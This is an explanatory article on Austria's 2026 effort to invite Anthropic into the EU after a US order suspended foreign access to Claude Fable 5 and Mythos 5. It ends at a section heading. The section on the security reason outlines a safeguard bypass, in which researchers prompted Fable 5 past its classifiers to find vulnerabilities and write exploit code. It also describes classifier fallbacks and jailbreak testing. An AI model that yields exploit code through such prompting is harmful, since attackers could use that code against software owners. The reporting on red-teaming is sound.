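# Austria's effort to bring frontier AI labs to the European Union

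## The June 2026 US order that cut off Anthropic's newest models

Austria's effort to bring frontier AI labs to the European Union began in June 2026, when Alexander Pröll, the Austrian state secretary for digitalisation, asked the European Commission to explore establishing the American company Anthropic inside the EU. A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The Austrian government released Pröll's letter on 28 June, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department had barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off that night. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

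Pröll wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty. The Commission, the EU's executive body, proposes EU laws and helps enforce them. Tech sovereignty is the ability of a state or the EU to use and control important technology without another power's permission. The EU already has an AI law, the AI Act of 2024, which applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

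### How customers reach a model, and who can stop them

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic does not give customers a copy. Claude runs on servers in data centres, and customers use it over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Anthropic offers this service directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

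A software developer uses Fable 5 by naming the model in each request to the provider. If the provider stops accepting those requests, the developer's product loses the model at once, and the developer cannot restore it from their own machines. The same is true for a business in Vienna with a paid contract and a student with a monthly subscription. The company that runs the service and whoever operates the servers therefore control access, as does any government that can give either of them a binding order. If customers had held the model's weights, an order to the company would not have stopped their copies from running.

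The US government issued its order under export controls, which require permission before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. US law also treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export.

### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and AI systems called classifiers checked its traffic for signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival one, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went only to members of Project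 Glasswing, a programme that gives selected defenders of important software access to Anthropic's strongest hacking models.

In more than 1,000 hours of testing, an outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards and opens up a wide range of forbidden tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, had made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic wrote that preventing them completely was probably impossible.

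The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time (11:21 pm in Vienna) on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. It was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes from a copy that Bloomberg saw. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

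That wording covers foreign nationals living in the United States as well as customers abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that it applied to the company's own foreign employees. Most news reports left out the export regulations' definition of a foreign person, which, as Harvard Law Review notes, excludes US citizens and lawful residents but includes organisations incorporated outside the United States. A German engineer with permanent residence in California would therefore have kept the right to use Fable 5, while a company in Linz would have lost it, even for an American employee.

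On 12 June, Anthropic announced that it had to disable both models "for all our customers", which included Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) instead reports that everyone outside the United States lost access, which contradicts Anthropic's statements. The confusion is understandable, because the order named only foreigners and Anthropic shut the models down for everyone in order to comply. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes this distinction correctly. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available everywhere.

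Lawyers and members of Congress questioned the order almost at once. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and to merely providing access to them. On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives wrote to the Commerce Department to ask which legal authorities it relied on (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, July 2026).

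### The security reason and Anthropic's reply

In his letter, Lutnick cited laws that let the government control civilian technology which an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes, but he gave no specific reason. Most of what the public knows about the government's motive comes from Anthropic, and the rest comes from a few remarks by the administration.

Anthropic first said, on the evening of the order, that the government believed someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company had received only verbal evidence. It described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws in it, and said the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that such a narrow finding should not lead to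 the recall of a commercial product, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt the release of new models. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

In its second account, on 30 June, Anthropic gave more detail and conceded slightly more. The report behind the order came from researchers at Amazon, one of the companies that sell access to Claude. They had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

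If those tests are right, foreigners could get elsewhere anything the reported technique would have given them, so the order did not keep it from them. This is a strong reply to the Amazon report, but a weaker one to the worry that may have prompted the order. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a small gap in the safeguards matters more than it would for a less capable model. Anthropic replies that it had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the Amazon technique got through only requests within that margin. Judging between the two views would require the Amazon report and the government's own assessment of it.

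Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that administration officials also put some of the blame on Anthropic, saying that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Anthropic later trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts ordinary coding work more often. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

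### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and talks went on for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. The list covered major US companies and government agencies, according to Reddie (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

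For two weeks, Americans and Europeans alike had no access to the models. After 26 June, access depended on where a user's organisation was. Approved American organisations could get Mythos 5 back, but European members of Project Glasswing could not.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, two days after Austria released Pröll's letter. The published record does not connect the two events, and the negotiations with Anthropic were well advanced by then. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in Lutnick's letter, a copy of which Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if the company broke its commitments.

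Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services and was due to follow on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Mythos 5 took longer to reach users abroad. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over its remaining Glasswing partners, both domestic and international. A one-line update the next day lists access to both models as restored but doesn't mention those partners.

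### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the same weeks

The restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 differed from those on Anthropic's models, although some reports group the models together as products that Washington blocked. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, but opened it only to a small group of trusted partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that the government had requested this limit and that it had shared the partners' names with the government. Quartz (2026) reported that the request came from the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy, and that access was to start with 20 partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer.

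On 9 July, after a limited preview of 13 days, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced general release, with a worldwide rollout over 24 hours. Access to the new model had been delayed, but no user lost a model they already had. OpenAI did not describe any limit by nationality, so an American company outside the small preview group waited as long as a European one.

It is less clear whether the delay was voluntary. OpenAI described it that way, as Fortune (2026) noted, and earlier in June President Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme under which labs would give the government up to 30 days of early access to powerful models. But OpenAI received the request while its main competitor's best models were offline by government order, which gave it good reason to agree. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

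### What European users lost

Europeans could use Fable 5 for three days, then lost access for between 18 and 19 days. Anthropic referred to a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure is worldwide and has no European breakdown, so the number of people affected in the EU is unknown.

The loss in capability is easier to measure. Customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, and comparison tables OpenAI published in July cover both models. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad measure of reasoning, coding and knowledge, Fable 5 scores 59.9 and Opus 4.8 scores 55.7. On the same firm's index for coding agents, the scores are 77.2 and 72.5. The gap is wider on SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult software test, where they score 80% and 69.2%. For most users, this meant returning to the model that had been Anthropic's best generally available one until 9 June. Subscribers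 also lost most of an introductory offer. Anthropic had included Fable 5 in its paid plans at no extra cost from 9 to 22 June, but the model was offline for the last ten of those days. When it returned, Anthropic included it for one more week, up to half of each user's weekly limit.

Security teams had more at stake. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack, Mythos 5 scores 78% and Opus 4.8 scores 40%. Axios wrote that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies, but that may overstate the effect on teams already in Project Glasswing. They had used Mythos Preview, which scores 74.2% on the same test, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, which implies that these teams could go back to it.

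European officials reacted more to the precedent than to the outage. On Sunday 14 June, a Commission spokesman said that Brussels was examining the practical consequences for European users and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The spokesman called the episode another example of why Europe had to strengthen its technological sovereignty, the Austrian magazine News reported in *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). The Commission also held talks with Washington about restoring access, according to The Next Web. Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off a model a "kill switch", and the Commerce Department still has that power under the terms of Lutnick's last letter.

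## What Austria proposed and the case it makes

Alexander Pröll wrote to the Commission while Fable 5 was still offline. He asked the Commission to treat the outage as a reason to bring the model's maker to Europe, but gave almost no detail on how that might happen.

### Pröll's office and its powers

Pröll belongs to the Austrian People's Party (ÖVP), the conservative party of Chancellor Christian Stocker. He is a state secretary in the Federal Chancellery, a post below minister. Under Article 78 of Austria's constitution, state secretaries help a minister run a department, speak for the minister in parliament, and must follow the minister's instructions. They attend cabinet meetings but have no vote. In May 2025, Pröll had 20 minutes as state secretary to answer an urgent question in the National Council, the lower house (Austrian Parliament, 2025).

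Much of his work concerns public administration. On 17 June, five days after the June order, the government presented a modernisation package called "Projekt X". It aims to stop requiring citizens and businesses to hand over data that a public authority already holds, according to APA-OTS's *Raschere Verfahren durch Digitalisierung* (2026). Other parts of the government control more of what an AI company would want. For example, the innovation ministry is buying high-performance AI computers and reviewing a law to speed up key technologies, according to BMIMI's *Industry Strategy 2035*.

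Pröll can therefore propose, negotiate and attract publicity, but he can't grant a large subsidy or change tax law on his own. He has even less power over EU law, because Austria is only one of 27 member states. This helps explain why he wrote to Henna Virkkunen in Brussels instead of making Anthropic an Austrian offer.

It is less clear how far the rest of the Austrian government stood behind him. Reuters reported the proposal as Austria's, and the government released the letter, which suggests that the chancellery at least approved of it. "Austria proposed" is therefore fair shorthand, but only one state secretary signed the letter, and there is no known cabinet decision on the proposal.

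### What the letter asks for

The Austrian tabloid Kronen Zeitung reported the story on the morning of Sunday 28 June in *Pröll forciert Ansiedelung eines KI-Giganten in EU* (Frings, 2026). The Next Web credits Bloomberg with the first report. Pröll's central request was that Europeans "jointly explore the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union".

Pröll's request was cautious: he asked the Commission to jointly "explore" whether something could work, and a Commission working group would have been enough to satisfy him. He did not ask the Commission to make an offer, propose a law or set money aside.

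"Establishment" can mean anything from a sales office to the seat of the parent company. Anthropic already had one in the weakest sense. In November 2025 Bavaria's digital minister, Fabian Mehring, welcomed the company's decision to come to Munich, where OpenAI had gone before it, according to the Bavarian government's *Nächster Digital-Coup in Bayern* (2025). That decision did not protect German customers in June. EU countries let foreign companies set up subsidiaries under ordinary company law, so Anthropic would not need an invitation from Brussels to open another office. Pröll presumably wanted something larger, as the word "strategic" suggests, but he did not define it.

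"Participation" is even vaguer. It might mean that Anthropic takes part in European research or infrastructure projects, or that Europeans take a stake in Anthropic, since the usual German word, *Beteiligung*, covers both taking part and owning shares. A European shareholder would get dividends and perhaps a vote, while a joint project might put computers or staff in Europe.

Journalists filled the gap in different ways:

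- The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* describes a plan to move the company's headquarters.
- *Österreich will Anthropic in die EU locken* (2026), a German-language report of 29 June, also describes a transfer of the company's seat, and rates the chances as slim.
- McCann (2026), in *Anthropic in the EU?*, lists a European subsidiary, a licensing arrangement or a deeper structural presence as possibilities that Pröll left open.
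- The Next Web adds an equity stake and a data-residency arrangement, under which customers' data would stay on servers in Europe.

The published wording does not commit Pröll to a headquarters move, which is the most dramatic of these readings and the easiest to dismiss. The objection that Anthropic will never leave San Francisco applies only to that reading.

### What the letter offers

Pröll said Europe could offer legal certainty, market access, capital, and values that suit the company. He cited no figures, laws or institutions for any of them.

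Legal certainty means that a company can know in advance what the law requires and plan accordingly. Pröll was betting that Anthropic, after its experience with the June order, would value slower and more predictable government.

Market access is harder to understand as an offer. Anthropic already sold to Europeans and the AI Act already covered it, so moving to Europe would change neither. The obstacle in June was American. The offer makes more sense for government contracts. In a debate on 3 June in the Federal Council, Austria's upper house, a speaker described EU plans for public-sector data to be processed on European-controlled infrastructure (Austrian Parliament, 2026). If those plans become law, an American lab could be shut out of some public work, and a European base might allow it to compete for that work again. Pröll did not make this argument in the published passages, but it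 would give his second offer some content.

Europe also has some bargaining power, though The Decoder considers it small. The Decoder notes that labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI count on European revenue to help pay for training runs and data centres, which the US market alone might not cover. This gives Europe leverage over the companies, but the decision in June lay with the Commerce Department.

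Pröll did not say whether the capital would come from subsidies, public investment or private investors. The source would affect both the scale of the funding and the law that applies. A member state that wants to give one company a large subsidy normally needs the Commission's approval under EU state-aid rules, which exist to stop governments from distorting competition. Virkkunen is a member of the Commission, but state aid is not in her portfolio.

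Pröll's argument about values was the most specific to Anthropic. He wrote that the company treats the ethical use of AI as a core conviction and puts safety ahead of speed. He argued that it "would not be constrained in Europe; it would be set free," because European regulation would suit a company with those priorities.

That sentence reverses the usual complaint that EU rules hold AI companies back. Pröll's readers would have known that earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to accept US government conditions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that President Trump had ordered the government to cancel its contracts with the company. If "free" means free from that kind of pressure, the claim has some basis. But Anthropic might still find European rules burdensome, since a company can agree with the purpose of a law and find compliance slow and expensive.

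Pröll's description of Anthropic also differs from how the company acted in its dispute with the Pentagon. The Decoder argues that Anthropic is deeply patriotic, and that in the dispute it worried chiefly about surveillance of US citizens and did not raise mass surveillance abroad. If so, shared values might not lead it to choose Europe over the United States when the two disagree, which is the situation Pröll was trying to prepare for.

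### The market of 450 million

Pröll wrote that the EU's single market of 450 million people had lost its connection to cutting-edge innovation "overnight".

The number is the EU's population. It is a reasonable measure of the market Europe can offer, but it overstates the harm, since far fewer people can have been using the models. The sentence also leaves out that Americans lost access too. By the time the letter became public, however, Europeans were being treated differently, because only American organisations could get Mythos 5 back.

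Pröll named no legal form, budget or timetable, and in the published passages he named no site. He asked for Anthropic to come to the European Union, without claiming it for Vienna. That made the idea easier for other governments to support, since they would not be helping Austria secure the company for itself, but it also left no government with an obvious reason to do the work.

He knew that people would doubt the idea, and he replied in the letter that they should not judge it by how easy it would be. Europeans had to decide whether to be "architects of our technological future" or "mere administrators of decisions made elsewhere". This is a good answer to the objection that the project is difficult, but it doesn't address the objection that the project would fail to achieve its purpose even if Anthropic agreed to come.

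### The argument step by step

In a LinkedIn post, Pröll gave his reasoning in its shortest form. If you do not produce a technology yourself and can use it only with permission, he wrote, it "is not a tool. It is a dependency." A full argument from there to an invitation needs several more steps, some of which Pröll supplied and some of which he left unstated. At its strongest it runs like this:

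1. European businesses, researchers and public bodies need frontier models, and no European company makes one that is equally capable.
2. The leading labs are American, so the US government can cut Europeans off with an order to the company, as it did in June.
3. Europeans have no vote on such an order and no means to delay it or appeal against it.
4. Paying customers are no safer, because a lab will obey its own government before it honours a contract abroad.
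5. A lab with a substantial base in Europe could go on serving Europeans when Washington objected, or would at least make Washington more reluctant to interfere.
6. Europe can offer enough in law, customers, money and values to make a lab consider coming.
7. Attracting an existing lab would secure access sooner than building a European one of the same quality.
8. The EU should therefore explore inviting a lab, and Anthropic is the best candidate because of its values and its troubles in Washington.

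The evidence for American control is strong. The June order showed that Washington was willing to use its power on three days' notice of a product launch, and McCann notes that European institutions had no way to challenge, delay or appeal it. The Next Web reports that Pröll stressed the difference between being a customer and having a guarantee. The damage was arguably small. Agora Strategy's *Dependence by Design* notes that the controls ended after 18 days, and most customers had an older model that was nearly as good. But the loss depended on how far Fable 5 was ahead of its predecessor, and a longer cut-off from a bigger advance would do more harm.

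The weak point is the claim that a European base would protect access. Pröll's case depends on this claim, but he did not defend it in any published passage. In McCann's hopeful version, an Anthropic with a real legal presence in the EU would operate under European jurisdiction and oversight, and would no longer be an American company supplying American technology from American soil. That might be true if Anthropic moved its ownership, staff, computers and model weights to Europe, but not if it only opened a subsidiary. Under the June order, a company incorporated in the EU counted as a foreign person, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to give its own European subsidiary access to the models. A smaller establishment would be easier to obtain but would do less for European users.

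The argument also omits an alternative. The Decoder cites the investor Xiaoyin Qu, who suggests that European companies could keep control by running Chinese models on their own hardware and adapting them with their own data. The publication replies that this only replaces dependence on Washington with dependence on Beijing, since Chinese developers could change their licences or withhold their best models "overnight". That is only half right, because a Chinese lab can withhold its next model but cannot switch off a copy that a European company already holds. Downloaded weights therefore give a firmer guarantee of continued service than an American lab's European office would, but a weaker guarantee of access to the best available model, because open models have stayed some months behind the leading closed ones.

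The best defence of the letter is that Pröll's conclusion is cautious. A study is justified as long as none of the seven premises is hopeless, whereas moving a company, or spending billions on it, would require all seven to be well supported. This caution also means that agreeing with Pröll commits the Commission to very little.

### Austria's earlier line on dependence

Concern about dependence predated the June order. On 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, a speaker in Austria's Federal Council compared digital technology to oil and gas. The speaker said Europe had grown comfortable with imported energy and ignored its dependence until the geopolitical situation changed, and warned that anyone who becomes blindly dependent on others for data, clouds and AI is open to blackmail. According to the parliamentary record, the speaker also said the EU spends €264 billion a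 year on US products.

The remedy discussed that day was European control. A speaker in the same debate linked the laws the Commission was now proposing to a joint political declaration in Vienna the previous September, which was adopted in Berlin in November. According to Reuters, the proposals are meant to strengthen Europe's own cloud, AI and semiconductor industries and reduce reliance on large US technology companies. The speaker in Vienna acknowledged that the negotiations would have to balance protection against openness.

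Pröll's letter identifies the same problem but proposes a different solution. McCann sees it as a direct extension of the Commission's plans, while The Next Web argues that it conflicts with them because it puts guaranteed access ahead of domestic ownership. The Next Web's reading is better. A law that favours European suppliers is compatible with an invitation to an American one only if someone decides when a company with American founders, investors and staff counts as European. Pröll did not say how he would decide that.

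### Replies from Brussels and other governments

On 15 June, the Monday after the shutdown and before the letter became public, Virkkunen said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for cooperation on powerful new AI models (China Daily, 2026). She treated the problem as one to solve with Washington. She was asking the Americans to trust Europe as a partner, and trying to lure away one of their leading AI companies would have been hard to reconcile with that request.

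The Next Web reported that she had not responded publicly to Pröll by 29 June, and no later reply from her or the Commission is known. No other member state is known to have endorsed the proposal. McCann had said that progress would require the Commission to take the idea seriously and other governments to support Austria. Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, which removed the most urgent reason for a reply.

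The closest follow-up in the EU institutions was a European Parliament hearing. On 14 July, the committee on the internal market and consumer protection questioned Anthropic about US control over access to frontier models and what this meant for Europe's sovereignty plans, according to White in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. A parliamentary committee can question a company, but it can't negotiate a relocation. The hearing shows that MEPs were discussing the concern behind Pröll's letter, but it isn't evidence that they were considering his remedy.

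A German politician had proposed something similar in March, after Trump ordered the cancellation of Anthropic's contracts. DW's *AI* (2026) reported that the politician, from the Social Democratic Party, the junior partner in the governing coalition, called the situation a "once-in-a-lifetime chance" and wanted Germany to offer to bring the company to Europe. In June, Pröll took the idea to the Commission in an official government letter. His reason was also more pressing than the one in March, when the dispute had not cut off European customers.

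### Criticism and debate in Austria

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the news site The Decoder, which called the initiative unrealistic. It thought the Commission was unlikely to act on it, and that prediction has held up so far. It also thought Anthropic was unlikely to accept an invitation while the Trump administration was inclined to retaliate. It said the letter read like an act of desperation after 20 years of failed digital policy, a claim about motive that is hard to test.

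A more concrete domestic complaint came before the letter. In the Federal Council debate on 3 June, Simone Jagl pointed out that the AI Act required every member state to set up a national AI authority by August 2025, and that Austria still had not done so. She directed the complaint at the government, according to the Austrian Parliament record. The delay is awkward for a government that would soon promote Europe's legal certainty to Anthropic, because companies cannot easily plan around a regulator that does not exist. It would matter less to Anthropic itself, since the Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, and the national authorities deal mainly with other uses of AI. The delay mostly affects Austrian businesses that build or use AI products.

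At least one of the National Council members who discussed the Anthropic episode in July drew a different lesson from Pröll's. On 9 July a speaker cited the US restriction, asked what would happen if Europeans lost such technologies in future, and gave strong research in Europe and Austria as the answer, according to the Austrian Parliament record. The next day another speaker called for a European AI gigafactory, a very large computing centre for training and running AI models, as a "huge magnet" for investment in Austria. Members of the liberal party NEOS applauded, as did one from Pröll's own ÖVP. The speaker also warned that without digital sovereignty Austria and Europe would be a plaything of others, according to the Austrian Parliament.

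The gigafactory proposal also aims to attract companies, but in a different way. Pröll wanted Europe to approach a particular lab and work out the terms together. The speaker on 10 July wanted to build something useful first and let investors come to it. Austria would still have the computers if no lab came. Unlike sending a letter, though, this plan requires someone to pay for the computers before knowing who will use them.

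### Autumn 2026: a new strategy and other priorities

Austria's only documented approach to a frontier lab dates from June and concerns Anthropic. Pröll made his offer of legal certainty in a letter that month, and its published passages do not mention OpenAI or Google DeepMind. None of his known actions in September was an approach to a frontier lab.

On 31 August and 1 September, Pröll led an Austrian delegation to LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh, to work on what his office called Austria's first digital partnership. APA-OTS's *Pröll* (2026) lists three aims: a joint working group with the Saudi investment ministry, a first pilot project in AI and digital administration, and a scheme to match Austrian companies with Saudi partners and public bodies. The programme also included a meeting with HUMAIN, the AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Pröll presented regulation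 as one of Austria's strengths, alongside research and infrastructure, and said Europe could learn from the Saudis how to move faster from planning to building. His pitch resembles the one in the June letter, which also presents European rules as an attraction, but in Riyadh he was seeking projects and customers for Austrian companies, not asking anyone to move to Europe.

On 14 September, Kronen Zeitung reported that Chancellor Stocker was scrapping Austria's existing "AI mission" more than three years before its end date and wanted a new strategy. Frings (2026) wrote in *Kanzler stampft alte „KI-Mission“ Österreichs ein* that it was now Pröll's turn to act. The order gave Pröll a much broader task than the letter had, and he could achieve something without an answer from Brussels. Two weeks later he told the newspaper Heute that he favoured rules for AI like those for nuclear weapons (*KI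 außer Kontrolle?*, 2026). A politician can want both strict international rules for AI and a leading AI company nearby, but a lab considering a move might still ask which of these aims would shape its working conditions.

Pröll presented his agenda on 19 November at the Austrian National Library, before about 300 guests from business, politics and research. The industry federation and the association of municipalities praised it, according to Leadersnet's *Prölls KI-Rede enthielt weitreichende Pläne für den Wirtschaftsstandort* (2026). He called the speech "Kipppunkt", or tipping point. The agenda has 15 fields of action and is open to public comment, and the government wants to turn it into a coordinated national strategy in the first half of 2027. APA-OTS's *KIPPPUNKT* (2026), the official announcement, puts five proposals at the top:

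- a European community for computing power, in which states would share part of their capacity;
- European ownership of TikTok's business in Europe;
- an international AI centre in Vienna under the United Nations;
- an Austrian programme for "physical AI", meaning AI in machines, vehicles and factories;
- a new state goal in the Austrian constitution.

Less than five months after the letter, Pröll's five headline proposals no longer included inviting Anthropic or any other frontier lab, though the idea may still appear among the 15 fields. Austrian coverage focused on matters that affect voters more directly, such as the 1,000 free AI courses reported in Heute's *Neuer KI-Plan für Österreich* (2026).

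His underlying argument had changed less than his proposals. In June he had warned against technology that Europe neither makes nor can use without permission. In November he said that Europe need not make every technology itself, but must be able to decide what infrastructure its future runs on. Both statements leave room for foreign technology under European control. In June he looked for that control in the presence of an American company, and by November he looked for it in computers that European states own or share. On industry, he said that Austria would not copy Silicon Valley and would build on its own strengths in engineering and automation. That plan is sensible for a country of nine million people, but it has no obvious place for a company that trains frontier models.

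The TikTok proposal is the most useful comparison with the offer to Anthropic. In both cases, a foreign company controls a service that millions of Europeans use, and Pröll wants Europe to gain more control over it. But Austria started the TikTok initiative jointly with Germany, and the options range from restrictions on the platform to a European takeover. The offer to Anthropic was meant to attract the company voluntarily with good terms, and no other government is known to have joined in making it. Stocker took another approach by proposing a UN centre where international experts would examine what powerful AI systems can do. Austria has already raised the idea internationally, and the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has welcomed it. Vienna already hosts several UN organisations, so Austria has some experience with this kind of invitation.

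## The case for European-owned AI instead of an American lab in Europe

Many Europeans who share Alexander Pröll's worry about dependence reject his remedy because they believe Europe controls a technology only when Europeans own it. An American lab with offices, servers and staff in the EU would still answer to an American board and the American government.

Shortly before the June order, Pröll was close to this view himself. In a speech to the Federal Council on 3 June, he compared digital technology to oil and gas and praised a new set of EU proposals that favour European-controlled suppliers, according to the official record, Bundesrat's *Digitale Souveränität* (2026). He also said that digital sovereignty meant neither isolation nor protectionism, which was consistent with the letter he wrote later that month.

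### The argument for ownership

The Decoder criticized Pröll's letter, writing that "real sovereignty requires Europe's own AI and, above all, its own infrastructure." The reasoning is that a model's owner decides who may use it, what it costs and whether it keeps running. Customers can negotiate these terms but can't set them, even if the supplier has an office in Europe.

An invited lab might even deepen the dependence. Every hospital or ministry that built its work around Claude would make a later withdrawal more expensive. Anthropic would also receive contract revenue that European competitors need to improve their own models.

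Harald Himmer, a Federal Council member from Pröll's party who used to work in telecoms, said on 3 June that European companies had bought IT services wherever they were cheapest, which made sense for each company but over time moved the business and the power to American firms. By that reasoning, a government that invites Anthropic because it has the best model today would be repeating the mistake. Stephan Auer-Stüger, a Social Democrat, said in the same debate that whoever has the data has the power. He wanted Austria to have its own cloud and servers so that it could decide where its data went.

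European suppliers, which have a commercial interest in the matter, make similar arguments. *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy*, by the European cloud providers' association CISPE, warns that a European intermediary could "launder a foreign-controlled service" into an approved one. Eurosmart (2026), which represents the digital security industry, wants authorities to recheck approved suppliers regularly in case their owners change. The telecoms association Connect Europe (2026) wants "real market opportunities for European providers" but also asks for sovereignty rules to be proportionate. All three were commenting on the EU's cloud bill, not on Pröll's letter.

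### A hospital whose model disappears overnight

In his letter, Pröll treats sovereignty as guaranteed access to the best technology, whoever owns it, while his critics treat it as domestic control. On 3 June, he asked who would protect citizens if someone far from Vienna decided that the software for taxes, pensions or patient records would stop working the next morning. That question is a good test of both views.

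Suppose a public hospital in Linz uses a model to summarise patient records, and Washington orders the model's maker to cut off foreigners tonight.

If the hospital buys from an American lab's European subsidiary, the doctors would notice nothing as long as the subsidiary has the weights, the servers and the staff to run them in Europe, and is legally free to ignore its parent company. But if the subsidiary needs its parent in California to check passwords, run the safety classifiers or approve the service, the summaries would stop. The hospital could sue, but a court would probably award it money some years later rather than restore the model that morning.

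If the hospital uses a European company's model on machines in Austria, the order does not apply to the supplier and the summaries continue. Domestic control clearly helps in this case, but it has two limits. European ownership does not protect the hospital if the supplier goes bankrupt or sells itself to a foreign buyer, which is the risk behind Eurosmart's demand. The machines also contain foreign chips. Pröll told the Federal Council that Europe uses about a fifth of the world's microchips and makes 7%. An American ban on chip sales would not immediately stop the hospital's computers, but it would make them hard to replace.

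If the European model is worse, the hospital also has to use a worse model on days when it doesn't need this protection. A ministry that pays pensions might accept that, since an interruption would harm people at once and the task may not need the best model, but a team that defends government networks against hackers might not.

To get through one night without its usual AI service, a hospital needs a copy of an adequate model that nobody abroad can switch off, and staff who know how to change over to it. These matter more than the supplier's nationality or location, though European ownership is one way to secure such a copy. Ownership becomes more important over several years, because someone has to build the next model and decide who gets it.

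### The sovereignty package of 3 June

The Commission presented its technological sovereignty package on the day of Pröll's speech, nine days before the June order. The package covers semiconductors, AI, cloud computing and open-source software, according to *Cloud and AI Development Act*, the European Parliament's summary of the main proposal. Pröll credited Austria with initiating the declaration behind it, which all 27 member states had signed in Berlin.

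The part most relevant to an American lab is the European Commission's draft *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The Commission objects that three non-EU companies control over 70% of Europe's cloud market, while EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. It warns that foreign laws can give foreign authorities access to European data and that foreign decisions can interrupt a service, as the June order did.

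The draft tries to increase supply and steer demand. On the supply side, each member state would have to designate at least one zone where data centres get permits within 12 months, and the Commission wants to triple EU data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The draft also lists "frontier AI" among eight research challenges. Its definition covers models that "approach, reach or exceed the current state of the art", so a European model could qualify even if it trailed the American ones.

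Public bodies would have to choose cloud services approved at one of four sovereignty levels. Level 1 is the minimum for ordinary public work. Governments would assess which public activities matter for public order, in sectors such as healthcare, energy, defence and justice, and assign each one level 2, 3 or 4. A public hospital could therefore fall under the stricter rules, while a private one could choose whether to carry out its own assessment, unless the Commission later made this mandatory.

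The levels apply to "cloud computing services", which plausibly include a model that customers use over the internet. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that Virkkunen presented the scheme as one for providers of "cloud and artificial intelligence services".

### Would an American lab's subsidiary qualify?

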